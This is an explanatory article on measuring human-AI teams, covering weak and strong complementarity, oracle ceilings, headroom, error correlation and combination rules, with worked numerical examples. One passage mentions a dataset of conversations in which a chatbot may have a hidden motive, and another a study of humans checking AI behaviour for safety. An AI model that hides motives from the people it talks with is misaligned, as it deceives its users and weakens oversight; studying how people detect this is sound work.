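# Weak and strong complementarity as benchmarks for human-AI teams

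## What weak and strong complementarity mean

Human-AI complementarity occurs when a person and an AI system do a task better together than either does alone. Most research on it concerns AI advice. For example, a program estimates how likely a patient is to return to hospital, or a defendant to reoffend, and a doctor or judge looks at the estimate and decides. To evaluate this arrangement, researchers compare performance on the same task under three conditions: people without the AI (the human alone), the AI without people (the AI alone), and people who can see the AI's output (the team).

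A team achieves weak complementarity when it does better than the human alone, and strong complementarity when it does better than both the human alone and the AI alone. Strong complementarity is harder to achieve because the AI alone may already do better than the human. A team often passes the weak test but fails the strong one in the same experiment, so one researcher can accurately report that the AI helps people and another that people make the AI's results worse.

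Let H, A and T stand for the accuracy of the human alone, the AI alone and the team. Then:

- weak complementarity: T > H
- strong complementarity: T > max(H, A)

When a lower score is better, as with the error of an estimate, the weak test becomes t < h and the strong test t < min(h, a), where h, a and t are the errors of the human, the AI and the team. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines complementarity this way, in terms of "loss" (a general word for error), and treats it as a yes-or-no property of a team on a given set of cases. In a table of earlier experiments that Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) compiled for *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, people guessing house prices alone missed by $331,000 on average, a statistical model missed by $200,000, and people who could see the model's estimate missed by $232,000. The team passed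 the weak test because its average error was $99,000 lower than that of people alone, but it failed the strong test because its error was $32,000 higher than the model's.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses the term "AI augmentation" for T > A, where the team outperforms the AI alone. Strong complementarity requires both T > H and T > A. People can pass the weak test, T > H, by copying every answer from a more accurate AI, and they can satisfy T > A by ignoring a less accurate one. Neither approach achieves strong complementarity, because the team only ties with its better member.

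The two benchmarks differ only when the AI alone scores higher than the human alone. If H is above A, then max(H, A) is H, so the weak and strong tests are the same. If A is above H, a team that scores above H but no higher than A passes the weak test and fails the strong one. The range of such scores widens as the AI's lead grows.

The two inequalities also have to hold in the same study. Suppose the human alone scores 60% and the AI alone 80% in one experiment, the human scores 80% and the AI 60% in a second, and the team scores 75% in both. Averaged over the two experiments, the team beats both the human alone and the AI alone, which average 70% each, but in each experiment it scored lower than the better of the two. The pooled results of Vaccaro and colleagues roughly follow this pattern.

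An experiment without an AI-alone condition cannot establish strong complementarity, however large the improvement over unaided people. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, makes this point and adds that some experiments cannot include that condition. If the outcome is how much a person learns, the AI alone has no score to compare, so only the weak benchmark applies.

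H is normally an average over many people, and researchers usually compare the team with whichever of H and A has the higher average. If half the people score 90%, the other half 60%, and the AI 75%, average human accuracy is 75%, so a team average of 78% passes the strong test. But an employer who let the stronger half work alone and gave the rest of the work to the AI would get 82.5%. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) accordingly labels its result "population-level" complementarity. It measures the size of the effect as T − max(H, A). In its stock-ordering experiment, the team scored 0.534 against 0.484 for the better of the other two conditions, a gain of about 10%. "Alone" can mean different things in different studies. In this experiment, people in the "human-only" condition had an ordering algorithm's recommendation but no language model.

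### One study, two verdicts

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with two tasks from one study, which used the same design and participant pool for both.

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Team | Team minus human | Team minus AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +17 points |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |

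The bird team passes both tests. The hotel-review team passes only the weak one, although it improves more on the human alone than the bird team does. Hotel reviews would therefore rank first by how much the AI helped people, even though the AI is more accurate on that task without them.

The study is *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023). It recruited 225 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and gave each of them 30 items to label. Each of the three tasks (the third was classifying satellite images) had three versions, with 25 workers per version. One group worked without AI. Another saw an AI's answer to every item. The last group saw the answers plus a warning on the ten items of a type the AI handled badly, for example that the model is 20% accurate for this type of item. The team scores of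 90% and 69% correspond to this last group. Workers who saw the AI's answers without the warnings did not differ significantly from unaided workers in overall accuracy on either task, so the answers alone were not shown to pass even the weak test.

Cabrera and colleagues used mock outputs instead of a real AI system. They set the outputs to be right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, 2 of 5 items of one difficult kind and 1 of 5 of another. That makes 22 of 30, or 73%, in every task, though they told participants that the AI was 90% accurate. MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, an article for managers, presents the hotel figures as a case of AI being the most successful at detecting fake reviews, but an experiment with invented outputs cannot show that. The figures also don't show how well a current model would do at either task. They are evidence of how people use advice with a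 particular pattern of mistakes.

These results are informative but limited evidence of that. On birds, humans alone did better than the AI alone, so comparing the team with unaided workers also tests strong complementarity. The gain was just significant (p = 0.048), with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 16 points. The evidence for a gain on hotel reviews was stronger, with an interval of 6 to 22 points. On satellite images, unaided workers already scored about 90%, and neither kind of help significantly changed their overall accuracy.

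The details of the mistakes explain some of the contrast. On a difficult pair of woodpecker species, workers who saw only the AI's answer did worse than workers who had no AI, because they trusted it. Workers who also saw the warning did as well on these birds as the unaided workers, and they relied on the AI for the easier birds. In the hotel review task, the warnings did not significantly improve performance on the reviews they were attached to. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that participants knew the AI was probably wrong on these reviews but still could not tell whether to overrule it. The teams could have scored above 73% if participants had reversed the AI's answer wherever a warning appeared and accepted it everywhere else. Since a review is either genuine or fake, this rule would have given the right answer on 26 of the 30 reviews, or 87%.

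### Where the names come from

The terms "weak" and "strong" come from research on groups of people. Larson (2010), in *In Search of Synergy in Small Group Performance*, used "synergy" for an objective gain in performance due to interaction among group members, and distinguished weak synergy from strong. Curşeu, Jansen and Chappin (2013) apply this distinction in *Decision Rules and Group Rationality*, defining weak synergy as a group doing better than its average member and strong synergy as it doing better than its best member.

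Their own experiment shows the gap between weak and strong complementarity in all-human groups. They had 617 first-year students answer ten questions about probability and risk on which intuition tends to mislead people, first individually and then in 176 small groups. Individuals averaged 4.4 correct answers and groups 5.1, but on average the groups did not outperform their best member. Groups that had to reach a consensus came closer to doing so than groups in which an appointed leader decided after hearing from the others.

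For a team of one person and one AI, Larson's strong synergy is the same as strong complementarity, but his weak synergy differs from weak complementarity because it requires the team to beat the average of its two members, (H + A)/2. This is a stricter test than weak complementarity when the AI is the better member and a more lenient one when the human is. For the hotel reviews, the average is 64%, so a team that scored 60% would improve on the human alone (55%) but fail Larson's weak test. For the birds, the average is 77%, so a team that scored 79% would pass his weak test despite doing worse than the human alone.

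The older meaning is still in use. *Wisdom of crowds and collective decision-making in a survival situation* computes weak synergy in human groups as the group's score minus the members' mean. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) applies the same baseline to teams of AI agents only, and finds that they consistently reach the average of their members but not the level of the best member. This second paper counts a tie as a success, whereas the inequalities above require a strict improvement. Because recent papers on AI may use either baseline for "weak synergy", it helps to check which one a paper means.

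Bansal and colleagues introduced the term "complementary team performance" to the study of AI advice in 2021 as a name for the strong benchmark. Many earlier experiments had reported that people made better decisions when the AI explained its recommendations, but Bansal and colleagues objected that in each experiment they tabulated, the AI would have done better alone than the team did. In their own experiments, the AI was about as accurate as the participants, and the teams outperformed both the people alone and the AI alone. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) credits Hemmer and colleagues with later defining the term more formally. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that the definition allows the team to give an answer that neither member proposed. For example, a person and a chatbot who disagree about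 a diagnosis may settle on a third one.

Vaccaro and colleagues adopted part of Larson's vocabulary. They call the strong benchmark "human-AI synergy" and note that it is analogous to strong synergy in human groups. For the weak benchmark they use "human augmentation" instead of "synergy", which avoids the confusion over the average member. These are now the most common names, and both *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) and *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated meta-analysis that updates itself, use them.

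| Name | Source | The team has to beat | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human augmentation | Vaccaro and colleagues | the human alone | weak complementarity |
| Human-AI synergy | Vaccaro and colleagues | both | strong complementarity |
| Complementary team performance | Bansal and colleagues | both | strong complementarity |
| Strong synergy | Larson | the best member | strong complementarity |
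| Weak synergy | Larson | the average member | neither |
| AI augmentation | Vaccaro and colleagues | the AI alone | neither |

### Two measures: Hedges' g and error correlation

Experiments on human-AI teams measure performance in percentages, dollars, minutes and ratings, so pooling their results requires a common unit. One such unit is Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation (the typical spread of scores, here from one participant to the next), with a small correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Vaccaro and colleagues reverse the sign of measures on which lower is better, so a positive g always means the team did better. A team's score on a given measure yields one g against the human alone and another against the better member, and the two can have opposite signs, as they would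 for the hotel reviews. An experiment that tests several versions of a team, or scores it on several measures, yields several such pairs. The size of g depends on the spread of scores as well as the gain, so a gain of 9 percentage points is a g of about 1 if participants' scores typically vary by 9 points, and about 0.5 if they vary by 18.

Error correlation is the extent to which the human and the AI are wrong on the same cases. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on 4% of cases. If their errors coincide completely, both are wrong on 20%, and neither can correct the other. Their errors can be related even if neither sees the other's answers, since, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* observes, both may rely on the same literature, data or conventional assumptions. Bansal and colleagues note that even a much less accurate member can be valuable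 if its errors are independent, because it may catch mistakes that the other misses. How much a team could gain therefore depends on how the errors fall across individual cases, not on H and A alone.

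## How an oracle sets an upper bound

Suppose a person and an AI answer the same questions without seeing each other's answers. An oracle is an imaginary chooser that has the answer key and picks the right answer whenever at least one of them gave it. No method of choosing between the two answers can score higher. Researchers use the oracle's score to estimate how much a person and an AI could gain from working together, often before they have a good method of combining the answers.

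### Oracle accuracy and headroom

Every question belongs in one of four cells:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human right | both right | human-only-correct |
| Human wrong | AI-only-correct | both wrong |

The AI's accuracy, A, is the both-right share plus the AI-only-correct share. The human's accuracy, H, is the both-right share plus the human-only-correct share. The oracle fails only when both are wrong, so:

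- oracle accuracy = A + human-only-correct share = H + AI-only-correct share

Headroom is the oracle's accuracy minus that of the better single member. Subtracting A leaves the human-only-correct share, and subtracting H leaves the AI-only-correct share. Subtracting the larger of the two accuracies leaves the smaller remainder, so:

- headroom = min(human-only-correct share, AI-only-correct share)

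Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, derive the same formulas for a study of how well people can help check AI behavior. They use "opportunity" for the share of questions that only the human answers correctly and "risk" for the share that only the AI answers correctly, because switching from the AI's answer to the human's gains a point on the first kind of question and loses a point on the second.

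Headroom cannot exceed the error rate of the team's better member. If an AI is right on 98% of questions, no human can add more than 2 percentage points by correcting it. Shi and colleagues therefore rejected datasets on which a model scored about 96%. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) likewise left a set of factual questions out of its combination tests because the AI got 98.3% of them right. These studies measured headroom on tasks where AI still made many mistakes, so their figures probably overstate the headroom in ordinary AI use.

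Headroom also depends on error correlation. Take an AI that is right 80% of the time and a human who is right 70% of the time. Those two figures are compatible with an oracle anywhere from 80% to 100%:

| How the errors fall | Both right | Human-only-correct | AI-only-correct | Both wrong | Oracle | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never on the same question | 50% | 20% | 30% | 0% | 100% | 20 points |
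| Independently | 56% | 14% | 24% | 6% | 94% | 14 points |
| With a correlation of 0.41 | 63.5% | 6.5% | 16.5% | 13.5% | 86.5% | 6.5 points |
| Human wrong whenever the AI is | 70% | 0% | 10% | 20% | 80% | 0 points |

For independent errors, the both-wrong share is the product of the two error rates, 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. Correlated errors add a further term:

- both-wrong share = (1 − A)(1 − H) + φ√(A(1 − A)H(1 − H))

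Here φ is the error correlation, which Shi and colleagues measured at 0.41 between AI models and small committees of human raters. With accuracies of 80% and 70%, the square root is 0.183, so a correlation of 0.41 adds 7.5 percentage points to the both-wrong share and lowers the oracle's accuracy by the same amount. In this example, the headroom falls to zero at a correlation of 0.76. The correlation cannot go higher because the human makes more errors than the AI, and some of them must fall on questions the AI gets right.

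To calculate an oracle, researchers need both members' answers to each question, and the human has to answer before seeing the AI's answer. Someone who has already seen it may repeat the AI's mistakes, which lowers the share of questions that only the human gets right.

The capture rate is the part of the headroom that an actual team or rule achieves:

- capture rate = (T − max(H, A)) / headroom

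In the example, a team that scores 82% beats the AI alone by 2 points. That is 31% of the headroom if the error correlation is 0.41, but only 14% if the errors are independent. A team that fails the strong test by scoring below its better member has a negative capture rate. When headroom is small, a change of a point or two in the team's score can greatly alter the capture rate.

Published headroom figures are not all measured from the same starting point. Xu and colleagues measure from the AI's score, even when humans score higher. On their dataset of conversations in which a chatbot may have a hidden motive, humans scored 83.3%, the AI 81.7% and the oracle 93.3%. They report 11.7 points of headroom, but measuring from the better member, here the humans, gives 10. The two methods agree when the AI is the better member.

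### Why the bound is too generous

The oracle beats both members whenever each is right on at least one question that the other gets wrong. This is nearly always true, so an oracle score above both members is weak evidence that a real team could beat them too.

The main problem with the oracle is that it relies on hindsight. If a person calls heads and an AI calls tails before every toss of a fair coin, the oracle is right every time, although nobody could have known which of them to believe. Many decisions in this literature depend on outcomes that are also partly unpredictable, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) object that studies often score people on how their decisions turned out, without working out the best result they could have achieved with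 the information they had.

Lucky guesses also inflate the oracle. If an AI is right on 80% of two-option questions, a coin flip will be right on half of the other 20%, so the oracle for the pair scores 90%. The coin adds 10 points of headroom without adding any information, and three coins would raise the oracle to 97.5%. The human in the example above is right 70% of the time, but pairing that human with the AI gives an oracle of only 86.5%, because their errors have a correlation of 0.41.

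The inflation depends on the number of options, because a random guess among K options corrects 1/K of the AI's errors on average. For this AI, that adds 5 points on four-option questions and almost nothing when the task is to name a film director. A low error correlation doesn't rule out this inflation, since the errors of random guesses are uncorrelated with anyone's.

Mistakes in the answer key can have a similar effect. When the members disagree on a two-option question, exactly one of them matches the key, whether or not the key is correct. If a random 10% of the key is wrong, a tenth of the questions that only the human got right are credited to the AI, and a tenth of those that only the AI got right are credited to the human. In the example with a correlation of 0.41, that would raise the human-only-correct share, and therefore the headroom, from 6.5 to 7.5 points. The datasets Shi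 and colleagues used had to have at least 90% correct labels, so errors on this scale were possible.

In another case, the label itself was hard to judge. Raters had to say which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. Three unaided raters correctly chose the reply that ended by asking about a film the user had watched, each with moderate confidence, while two AI models chose the other reply. Neither the raters nor the models had access to the earlier conversation, where a film might have come up. This counts as a human-only-correct question, although the AI's choice was reasonable given the information available.

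One check on these problems is to build a second oracle from two AI models, as Shi and colleagues did with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The two-model oracle scored 74.9%, compared with 78.1% to 79.1% when either model was paired with a human committee. The models' errors were also more closely correlated with each other (0.60) than with the humans' errors (0.41). Adding the human committee's answers to a model's therefore raised the oracle's score more than adding a second model's answers did. The humans may not have known more, however, because frequent guessing would also make their errors less correlated with a model's.

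Researchers could address that more directly with a control that simulates a human who guesses. They would shuffle a person's answers among the questions and recalculate the oracle. Shuffling preserves how often the person chose each option but removes any connection between the answers and the questions. Shi and colleagues do not report this control, and 800 of their 3,957 questions were choices between two chatbot replies, where guessing matters most.

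A person can do worse than a coin flip on the questions the AI gets wrong, because what misleads the AI can also mislead the person. The person can still be more useful than the coin if something, such as how sure they are, helps indicate when they are right, since nothing indicates when a coin flip is right.

### When a team can beat the oracle

The oracle is an upper bound only for teams that choose one of the two original answers. Numerical estimates can be averaged instead, as forecasters often do. Suppose a house sells for $500,000 after a person estimated $450,000 and an AI $540,000. The oracle picks the AI's estimate, which is off by $40,000, but the average, $495,000, is off by only $5,000. The average is more accurate than the closer estimate when one estimate is too high, the other is too low, and the larger error is less than three times the smaller. If both are too high or both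 too low, the average cannot be more accurate than the closer one.

With numerical estimates, a team can also pass the strong test while making poor use of its members. Suppose a person estimates one house's price exactly and misses another's by $10,000, while the AI does the reverse. Each has an average error of $5,000. A team that misses both prices by $4,000 beats both members on average, even though one of them had the exact price each time. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* sets out a stricter benchmark that compares the team with the best available prediction on every case before averaging. Even the oracle does not improve on its members by this standard, because it only selects the best of their predictions in each case.

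A team can also beat the oracle by settling on an answer that neither member gave. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*, describe how this might happen when a radiologist suspects a malignant tumor and an AI finds no cancer. Combining the parts of the scan the AI relied on with the patient's history may lead the team to the correct diagnosis, a benign tumor. This is harder on a question with only two options, because if both members are wrong, they have given the same answer and the team would have to reject it.

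Psychologists had asked decades earlier whether human groups do better because members stimulate each other or simply because there are more of them. Shaw had found that groups were better than individuals at solving problems, and suggested that interaction was the reason. Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, re-examined Shaw's data about twenty years later and argued that ability alone could account for the difference. In the simpler of their models, a group solves a problem if at least one member can solve it. When each of k members has a probability P of solving it independently, the group's probability is:

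- 1 − (1 − P)^k

If their errors are independent, three people who each solve 40% of problems would solve 78% as a group without helping one another, because only one of them has to succeed on each problem. Under the same assumption, the oracle accuracy for the 80% AI and the 70% human is 1 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 94%.

A eureka problem has a solution that is obviously right once someone proposes it, like the combination to a lock. The oracle is a realistic target on such problems because a team can recognize the right answer without an answer key. It is much less realistic for judging whether a hotel review is fake.

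Lorge and Solomon's model also has a different purpose from the modern oracle. Hoppe's *Individual and Group Memorization and Problem-Solving* used it in two experiments as a baseline, adjusted for group size, to judge what interaction adds. Research on human-AI teams uses almost the same quantity as an upper bound. The two uses are compatible, since a team that scores above the oracle for its members' independent answers must have done something other than choose between them.

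### Complementarity potential and effect

Hemmer and colleagues provide formulas that separate the gains from choosing well from the gains that need a new answer. They work with loss, so h, a and t are the average errors defined earlier, and a perfect decision has a loss of zero. Write hᵢ, aᵢ and tᵢ for the losses on case i. The complementarity potential is the distance from the better member to perfection:

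- potential = min(h, a)

It has two parts. If the AI is the better member overall, these are:

- inherent potential = average of max(0, aᵢ − hᵢ)
- collaborative potential = average of min(hᵢ, aᵢ)

Inherent potential is what the team could gain by switching to the weaker member's answer wherever that member does better. Collaborative potential is the loss that remains after those switches, which only an answer neither member gave could remove. On each case the two parts add up to the AI's loss, so their averages add up to the total potential. If the human is better overall, hᵢ and aᵢ change places in the inherent part. For questions that are simply right or wrong, the inherent potential is the headroom and the collaborative potential is the both-wrong share.

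The complementarity effect is the part of the potential that the team realizes:

- effect = min(h, a) − t

A positive effect means the team passes the strong test. In the house-price experiment that Bansal and colleagues tabulated, the potential equaled the model's average error of $200,000, and the effect was −$32,000.

The effect also has an inherent and a collaborative part. Hemmer and colleagues define them through a list of cases, which can be condensed as follows when the AI is better overall:

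- inherent effect = average of max(0, aᵢ − max(tᵢ, hᵢ))
- collaborative effect = average of max(0, min(hᵢ, aᵢ) − tᵢ) − max(0, tᵢ − aᵢ)

The inherent effect counts the team's improvements on the AI up to the level of the human's answer. The collaborative effect adds any improvement beyond both the human and the AI, and subtracts every case where the team does worse than the AI.

Their worked example has 25 decisions. The AI gets 13 wrong, the human gets 15 wrong, and both are wrong on 5. The human is therefore right on 8 of the AI's 13 errors, which makes the inherent potential 8 and the collaborative potential 5. The team in the example makes 9 errors:

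| | Inherent | Collaborative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| Effect | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The team adopted the human's correct answer on 3 decisions and found the right answer on 3 others that neither member had solved. It also got 2 decisions wrong that the AI had got right. Hemmer and colleagues subtract these 2 errors from the 3 new correct answers, which leaves a collaborative effect of 1.

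That subtraction makes the collaborative effect difficult to interpret. A team often loses a correct AI answer by following the human instead. This is a bad choice between existing answers and need not involve collaboration. Even a fixed rule that never produces a new answer can have a negative collaborative effect. Reporting the 3 new answers and the 2 lost ones separately would be more informative than reporting only the difference of 1.

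Hemmer and colleagues say that their example team realized 31% of its potential, or 4 of 13 decisions. Its capture rate is 50%, or 4 of 8, because headroom leaves out the five decisions that both members got wrong. Including those five allows for the team finding answers that neither member had alone, but it also assumes that a perfect score is possible. Nobody can predict every sale price to the dollar, so no team could realize all of its potential on a task like that.

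### Tighter ceilings

A fairer ceiling is the best score possible without the answer key. If the 80% AI and the 70% human make independent errors on two-option questions, they disagree on an average of 38 of every 100 questions, and the AI is right on 24 of those 38. Someone who sees only the two answers, and has no reason to think either member's reliability depends on which answer it gives, should always follow the AI. The ceiling is then 80%, the same as the AI's score alone, compared with 94% for the oracle.

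Knowing when the human is confident can raise this ceiling. Suppose the human is certain in half of the disagreements and is right in 12 of those 19 points, but in only 2 of the other 19. The best rule is to follow the human when the human is certain and the AI otherwise, which gives 56 + 12 + 17 = 85%. Replacing the human with a coin would leave the ceiling at 80%, however many points the coin added to the oracle.

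*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* derives general bounds for rules based on confidence, which do not cover discussions that produce new answers. Xu and colleagues used their own data to estimate the upper bound for a rule that uses the AI's answer when its confidence is above a threshold and the human's answer otherwise. They chose the threshold that worked best on the test questions themselves. Although this choice favored the rule, it achieved only 7.1% of the headroom, and adding the human's confidence did not help. Rules of this kind therefore could not achieve most of the headroom, though a rule that used the content of the questions might have done better.

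Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define a ceiling that includes the content. They imagine a rational decision-maker who sees the case, the human's answer and the AI's answer, and who knows how often each member is right in every kind of situation. On each case this decision-maker follows whichever member has the higher expected score. The average result is the rational benchmark. The rational baseline is the score from always following the better member, max(H, A), and the difference between the two is the value of rational complementation:

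- Δ = rational benchmark − rational baseline

Δ serves the same purpose as headroom but doesn't rely on hindsight. Guo and colleagues also use it to explain why a team falls short. They calculate the score of a rational decision-maker who, when the human and the AI disagree, must follow the AI as often as the participants did but can choose in which cases. The gap between the benchmark and this score is the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The gap between this score and the participants' performance is the discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. They express both losses as fractions of Δ.

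Guo and colleagues applied this method to three earlier experiments. In one by Lai and Tan, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the benchmark was only slightly above the baseline because the AI was so much better than the people. Guo and colleagues conclude that the design was poorly suited to studying complementarity. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues with law school admission questions, teams passed the strong test but achieved only a small part of Δ. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis showed that participants did follow it too often, but that this hurt their performance much less than following it on the wrong questions. In the third experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again, and they did better when they gave a probability than when they answered yes or no.

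The rational benchmark is difficult to estimate when every case is a different text, because the data contain no repeated situations that show how often each member is right. If each text is treated as its own situation, the decision-maker already knows the outcome, as the oracle does. Guo and colleagues use this version as an upper estimate. For a lower estimate, they group similar cases, find the best choice for each group, and check the result on held-out data.

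Guo and colleagues use the upper estimate for their main results. This makes the hotel-review finding more convincing, since even a generous estimate left little room for improvement. Their finding that the law school questions left substantial room for improvement depends more on the lower estimate, which they say supports the same conclusions.

Their 2025 framework lets the decision-maker take any action, not just choose between the two original answers. The value of a piece of information is how much it improves the best achievable score. In their example, the decision is whether to carry an umbrella, with a penalty of 100 for getting caught in the rain without one and 50 for carrying one on a dry day. If it rains on 30 days out of 100, the best policy with no other information is never to carry an umbrella, for a total penalty of 3,000. Suppose a forecast predicts rain on 25 days and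 is right on 20 of them, while it also rains on 10 of the other 75 days. Following the forecast reduces the penalty to 5 × 50 + 10 × 100 = 1,250, so the forecast is worth 1,750. An oracle would have a penalty of zero, but no one using this forecast alone can do better than 1,250.

Guo and colleagues measure what an AI could add to a person's decisions by comparing the best score achievable from those decisions alone with the best score achievable from the decisions and the AI's predictions together. Swapping the roles gives the value that the person could add to the AI. A coin flip would add no value in either role. In an online experiment, an AI with more of this complementary information produced larger gains over people working alone, which supports the measure on the weak benchmark.

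*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses a similar ideal decision-maker to work out what determines the gain from AI access over the human alone. A more capable AI increases the gain. Overlap between what the human and the AI know reduces it, and so does greater human expertise, because an expert has less to learn from the AI. Access to the AI can never make this decision-maker worse off, so the paper attributes any failure of complementarity to the way real people use AI. But even an ideal decision-maker can beat the AI only if the human has useful information that the AI lacks.

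These ceilings also depend on which information the researchers include. If a radiologist remembers something about a patient that appears in neither the scan nor the initial diagnosis, and mentions it only when the AI disagrees, the team can score higher than a ceiling calculated from the scan and the two diagnoses.

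## When a combination rule can beat both members

Unlike an oracle, a real combination rule has to work without the answer key. If it picks either the human's answer or the AI's, its choice affects accuracy only when exactly one of the two is right. The choice makes no difference when the answers agree, or when they differ but are both wrong, which can happen on questions with more than two options.

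### The disagreement threshold

Suppose the AI is the better member, and a rule picks the right answer in a fraction q of the cases where exactly one member has it. Then:

- T = both-right share + q × (AI-only-correct share + human-only-correct share)
- A = both-right share + AI-only-correct share

The both-right share cancels, so the rule beats the AI when:

- q > AI-only-correct share / (AI-only-correct share + human-only-correct share)

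If the human is the better member, the human-only-correct share goes on top instead.

In the AI safety tasks that Shi and colleagues collected, only the AI was right in 15.5% of cases and only the human in 12.7%. To beat both members, a combination rule must pick the correct answer in more than about 55% of these disagreements (15.5 / 28.2). In the more varied tasks of Xu and colleagues, the shares were 27.9% and 8.9%, so a rule must pick correctly in more than about 76% (27.9 / 36.8).

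Always following the AI already achieves the required 76%. A rule can therefore follow the AI by default and switch to the human only when there is good reason to. It beats the AI if its switches correct more errors than they introduce. With the second pair of shares, switching on 2% of cases and being right to do so in three quarters of them would raise accuracy one percentage point above the AI's.

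Those cases are hard to find. A random switch among the disagreements would be right 45% of the time with the first pair of shares and 24% with the second. The rule's signal must raise that figure above 50%.

The threshold can also be written in terms of the accuracy gap, because the difference between the two one-sided shares equals A − H:

- threshold = 1/2 + (A − H) / (2 × share of cases where exactly one member is right)

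A larger gap raises the threshold. So does a higher error correlation, because it leaves fewer cases where only one member is right.

Choosing at random cannot reach the threshold. If a rule follows the human with probability w on every case, its expected accuracy is wH + (1 − w)A, which lies between H and A. Choosing by fair coin flip would score 63.9% on the first set of tasks, where the AI alone scores 65.3%, and 59.4% on the second, where the AI alone scores 68.9%. Sending every fourth case to the human has the same problem unless the order of the cases is related to who is right.

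### Rules with fixed weights

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, prove a more general version of this result. They divide a task into types of case, such as types of patient, and give the human and the AI an average loss on each type, hᵢ and aᵢ. They assume that the team's loss on a type depends only on these two losses and lies somewhere between them:

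- tᵢ = wᵢhᵢ + (1 − wᵢ)aᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight on the human, from 0 to 1. If the weight is the same for every type, the team's average loss lies between h and a, so the team cannot pass the strong test. It also cannot pass if one member is at least as good as the other on every type, or if neither member's loss varies between types.

When the AI is better overall, the team beats it if and only if:

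- covariance of wᵢ with (aᵢ − hᵢ) > (h − a) × average weight on the human

The left side measures how well the weights follow the human's relative strengths. The right side measures the added error from giving any weight to the weaker member. Donahue and colleagues illustrate this with two invented examples of grading disease severity. In both, the two types of patient are equally common, the human is off by 0.75 grades on average, and the AI is off by 0.50.

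| Example | Patients | Human's loss | AI's loss | Weight on human | Team's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less varied | Type 1 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| Less varied | Type 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| More varied | Type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| More varied | Type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.46 |

Both examples use the same weights, but the team's average loss is 0.53 in the first and 0.45 in the second, so only the second team beats the AI. The covariance is 0.100 in the first and 0.175 in the second, and the added loss it must offset is 0.125 in both.

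The team's advantage depends on how much the difference between the human's and the AI's losses varies from type to type, so the two don't need opposite strengths. In a further example, both do worse on type 1 (1.48 and 0.53) than on type 2 (0.02 and 0.47), and with the same weights the team's loss is again 0.45.

The model also implies that no team passing the strong test can improve on the unaided human for every type of case. If one did, the AI would have to be better than the human on every type, which rules out strong complementarity. In the more varied example, type 2 patients get worse assessments from the team (0.46) than from the human alone (0.35).

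These results depend on the assumption that the team's loss lies between its members' losses. Donahue and colleagues say that this assumption describes a person who interpolates between two predictions, but interpolation can violate it. In the house-price example above, the average of a low estimate and a high one was closer to the truth than either. A fixed-weight average of numerical estimates can therefore pass the strong test. Fixed proportions are sure to fail it only when the rule has to choose one answer or the other.

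### Why confidence offers no guarantee

An obvious way to vary the weights is to follow whichever member is more confident. This can make the team less accurate than either member alone, even when both are calibrated, meaning that when one of them gives a probability of 80%, the event happens 80% of the time. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove that the same is true of every deterministic rule that turns such probabilities into a yes-or-no answer, unless the rule essentially always follows the same member.

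A small example, built in the same way as their proof, shows how this can happen. A doctor and an AI estimate the probability of a fracture in 32 patients:

| Patients | Fracture | AI's estimate | Doctor's estimate | More confident member's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | 80% | 25% | Yes (wrong) |
| 12 | Yes | 80% | 100% | Yes |
| 1 | Yes | 100% | 25% | Yes |
| 3 | No | 25% | 80% | Yes (wrong) |
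| 12 | Yes | 100% | 80% | Yes |
| 1 | Yes | 25% | 100% | Yes |

The AI and the doctor are both calibrated. The AI assigns an 80% probability of fracture to 15 patients, of whom 12 have one, and 25% to four patients, of whom one does. The same is true of the doctor. Each alone is right about 28 patients, but following the more confident one is right about only 26, as is averaging their probabilities. To beat both, either rule had to be right in more than half of the eight disagreements, but each was right in only two.

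The rule fails because the AI's 80% estimate is accurate on average but not for the patients whom the doctor puts at 25%, none of whom has a fracture. Anyone with a record of both estimates and the outcomes would notice this and could get all 32 patients right.

The theorem allows one exception, which is when a calibrated member gives a probability of exactly 0% or 100%. Such a prediction is never wrong, so a rule can always follow it. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest that one member decide and the other override only obvious mistakes. A probability of 95% is not enough, because it may be badly wrong in just the cases where the other member disagrees.

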